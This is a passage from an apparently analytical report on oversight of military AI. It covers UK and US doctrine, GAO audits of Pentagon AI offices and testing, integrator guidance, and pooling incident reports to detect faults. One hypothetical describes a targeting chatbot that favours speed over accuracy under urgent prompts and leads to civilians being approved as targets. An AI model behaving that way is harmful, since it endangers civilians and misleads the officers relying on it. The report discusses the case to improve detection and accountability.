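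A more basic criticism, cited by Müller and colleagues, is that JSP 936 is "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and treats civilian deaths as something to trade off. The ministry deliberately avoided listing acceptable and unacceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends mostly on how a team builds and uses a system. But under the directive's one firm rule, if a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

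### Ten pillars for integrators

Integrators get little official guidance. The published summary of NATO's AI strategy, for instance, mentions integration only when discussing how different tasks fit together. Müller and colleagues propose ten "pillars" for integrators, adapted from a set they wrote for developers of mathematical tools. Official principles tend to describe the result everyone should reach, and the pillars are meant to help integrators reach it. The three pillars on communication, feedback and emergency response deal most directly with missing information.

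Information has to pass both up and down the supply chain. In the earlier example of the vehicle-labelling model, the developer needed to know how the integrator was using the scores, and the integrator also had to tell the analysts what a label meant and how often it was wrong.

Feedback works only if an analyst who finds a wrong label can report it to someone who can get the model or the map changed.

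Planning for an emergency means deciding who can switch the system off, how users will hear about it and what they will use instead. The captain of the towboat that capsized in California had no way to stop the drone he was towing. When security software quarantined an application on the Army's NGC2 network, anyone who depended on it would have needed a substitute, perhaps the whiteboard maps that some soldiers kept.

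The pillars are untested proposals, which Müller and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical case in which an integrator fits an off-the-shelf language model into military decision-making. The pillars also leave in place the main reason integrators stay silent, which is that the people who most need to hear bad news can often fire them. The paper also recommends ways to train and employ integrators, and the terms of employment may matter more than the pillars. An integrator whose contract lets her report a hazard to someone outside the project has less to fear from a commander who wants the project finished.

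### Learning from mistakes in use

Some faults appear only after a system is in use, however careful the testing. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that armed forces are too ready to call the resulting deaths accidents. The first death may be an accident, but after that the armed forces could know about the fault.

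Kwik imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misreads a pattern in local clothing from a certain angle. Testers had included local clothing in their tests but missed the problem. Several platoons have similar incidents, and none has reason to think its own was more than bad luck.

Pooling the platoons' reports would make the problem easier to detect. Suppose everyone believes that the drone makes one such mistake in 1,000 attacks. A platoon that has made 50 attacks then has about a 5 per cent chance of having seen at least one, so a single mistake could plausibly be bad luck. But if ten platoons have made 50 attacks each and six of them report one mistake, the total is six mistakes in 500 attacks. At an error rate of one in 1,000, six or more mistakes would occur by chance in only about one in 70,000 sets of 500 attacks. An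 officer who saw all ten reports could conclude that something was wrong with the drone before anyone knew that clothing was the cause.

Kwik wants reports like these to reach both the people who review the system, so that they can reassess it, and the commanders still using it, who could ground the drones in that region during the review. He does not claim that the law strictly requires this, and he assumes that the armed force is acting in good faith. He also acknowledges that military doctrine already includes many of these practices, and that the difficulty is carrying them out consistently.

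His other example is harder to fix by reporting. Officers under pressure type urgent-sounding requests into a chatbot that helps analyse targets. The model responds by putting speed ahead of accuracy, and nobody notices until an outside group shows, after a month of use, that many of the approved targets were civilian. The officers had nothing to report because they did not know they had made mistakes. To find such mistakes, somebody has to check what the missiles hit, at least for a sample of strikes.

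Telling the supplier about a fault may not be enough if nobody records it for other users. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency used a company's software to find damaged buildings in aerial images after disasters. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the agency's staff told the company the model had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, but did not record this. They also expected mistakes in regions that looked different from the training images. The agency then kept the company on for another 12 months, during which colleagues elsewhere could have used the same contract without knowing about these problems. The agency has since retired the software.

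The British ministry wants to give military units their own responsible-AI officers, who would report incidents and pass on new guidance, much as existing safety officers do. It says early examples have worked well. The scheme depends on people believing that nobody will use a report against them, and on someone comparing reports from different units. In the United States, GAO recommended that test plans include agreements on how users will keep giving feedback on the system being tested. The Pentagon accepted most of the review's 13 recommendations at least in part. According to a GAO presentation, it rejected only the one to the Navy about these agreements.

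Many Ukrainian drone units deal directly with the companies and workshops that make their drones. They tell the engineers by phone or messaging app what failed, so no office in between can lose or soften the message. A modified drone can reach the unit within weeks.

The speed also causes problems. Units with good contacts get better drones than other units, and the army ends up with many slightly different versions to repair and train people on. A change that defeats the jamming on one part of the front may not work on another, and the enemy can learn from an intercepted message which weakness to exploit. There may be no central record of faults, so another unit may have to discover the same one for itself. These problems are tolerable for a cheap drone that flies once, but they would be much harder to accept for Maven, because a change that suited one headquarters could mislead some of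 its 100,000 other users.

### One owner for each hazard

The main objection to most of these remedies is that they produce more paperwork, which spreads responsibility among more people. The more people who sign a document, the more reason each has to assume that someone else has checked it. The usual reply is that each hazard should have one named owner, however many people read about it.

Whether it helps to send a warning to more people depends on how far each of them relies on the others to act. Suppose an officer who knows that a warning is hers alone would act on it nine times in ten. If five officers receive the same warning and each expects another to deal with it, each might act only three times in ten. The chance that at least one of them acts is then about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵), lower than the 90 per cent with one owner. If each acted four times in ten, the chance would be about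 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵), slightly higher than with one owner. An armed force could have the advantages of both a single owner and several readers if it named one officer as responsible and the other four could still speak up.

The named owner needs enough authority to make changes. Otherwise, naming one mainly helps investigators assign blame after something goes wrong. In the Nimrod's case, the person given responsibility for the safety case was too junior for the job.

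Giving someone enough authority to deal with a hazard is hardest when the hazard crosses organisations. Suppose the Pentagon had made one person responsible for the risk that old entries in the target database could lead to an attack on civilians. An officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency could have corrected the entries, and an officer at Central Command could have asked for a strike to be delayed, but neither could have done both. The officials with authority over both organisations are at the very top of the Pentagon, and none of them would have had time to read an analyst's note about a school.

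The owner does not need to control everything if she can stop the dangerous use. An officer at Central Command, for example, could have had the power to hold back any target that nobody had compared with a recent image. Her commander could still have overruled her when the attack was urgent, but only in writing and under his own name. This would have taken some time, and an overcautious officer could have held back too many targets. But the written record would have shown who decided to go ahead without a check, which is still not public in the case of Minab.

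Organisations can assign an owner only to a hazard that someone has identified. In the bus example, each of the three firms could have named an owner for a 1.5-second delay, but none would have foreseen the attack. Somebody, usually the integrator, also has to be responsible for the combined system and look for hazards in it.

The objection therefore holds for documents that mainly record that someone approved something. It is much weaker against the entry about tankers, which is short, changes what an operator does at dusk and identifies whom to call. A defence ministry could reasonably add entries like it and require fewer signatures.

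### The connecting offices in 2026

Several of the US offices that would carry out these remedies are short of staff or have only recently resumed work.

GAO examined a non-representative sample of 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including four by the Pentagon, and reported in April 2026 that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI. Officials said no policy required them to. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get something working quickly, and Maven's managers then found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. They now add performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. Another office buying targeting software could use that knowledge, but officials at every agency GAO spoke to said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

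The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads its work on "Responsible AI", the department's term for making its AI safe and trustworthy. The department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. At the time, the office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

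The Pentagon has a council where the services can compare their problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings, reports that officials blamed other priorities. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that working together would have helped to solve. The council still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets. The Marine Corps also said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

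GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten cases cannot represent all 378, but a scheme like Kwik's would have little to collect without monitoring.

The office had also moved down the hierarchy. It had reported directly to the deputy defense secretary, who placed it under the head of research and engineering in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes supporters who expected this to bring laboratories and battlefields closer together, and Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, who thought the armed forces would take it as a sign that AI "isn't a priority". The Pentagon has since put AI at the centre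 of its plans, so he was wrong about AI in general. His worry fits the office's Responsible AI work better, because officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies there during the restructuring.

The Pentagon's operational test office, which independently judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, lost far more people. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cut by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Staffing had recovered to 45 by that September.

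GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office now oversees few of the weapons that the Pentagon is buying fastest. Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on one accelerated route.

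GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case of this happening. Such cases would be hard to find because the office that would have documented the faults lost its staff. In August 2026 the Pentagon also stopped publishing reports on weapons testing (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Officials can still share results internally, but outside engineers will find it harder to learn what went wrong with someone else's weapon.

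### The case for speed

In November 2025, Hegseth gave a reason for accepting less scrutiny: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept a greater chance of buying disappointing equipment so that troops are less likely to face a better-equipped enemy. Delay can kill, as it did at Dhahran, where the software that would have corrected Patriot's clock arrived the day after the Scud struck. Officials at the US veterans' department told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time an AI model is long out of date.

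The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Some of what the board might remove deserves to go, including rules that keep one agency's data out of another's software. Those rules are one reason a note like the one about Minab can go unread, and the strategy makes removing such obstacles a priority.

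But *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, from Air University, reports that Hegseth's list of barriers includes "test and evaluation" alongside data sharing. Easier data sharing helps warnings reach the people who need them, but if the Pentagon skips a test, there may be no warning to share. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. In that time, evaluators can run a new model on saved questions and compare its answers with the old model's, but they are unlikely to learn how officers will phrase their requests under pressure, which was the problem in Kwik's hypothetical chatbot example.

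Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support much of the dismantling of the old system but think that the Pentagon has not built enough to replace it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning confidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but did not name an office to provide it or direct any money to it. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators stop trusting a model whose faults nobody has identified and work around it. The department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, even with the board in place.

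Some of the remedies would take little time. A developer that already knows its detector misidentifies tankers at dusk could write the handover entry in an afternoon, and a command could name the person responsible the same day. Replacing the electronic warfare specialists the test office has lost would take much longer.
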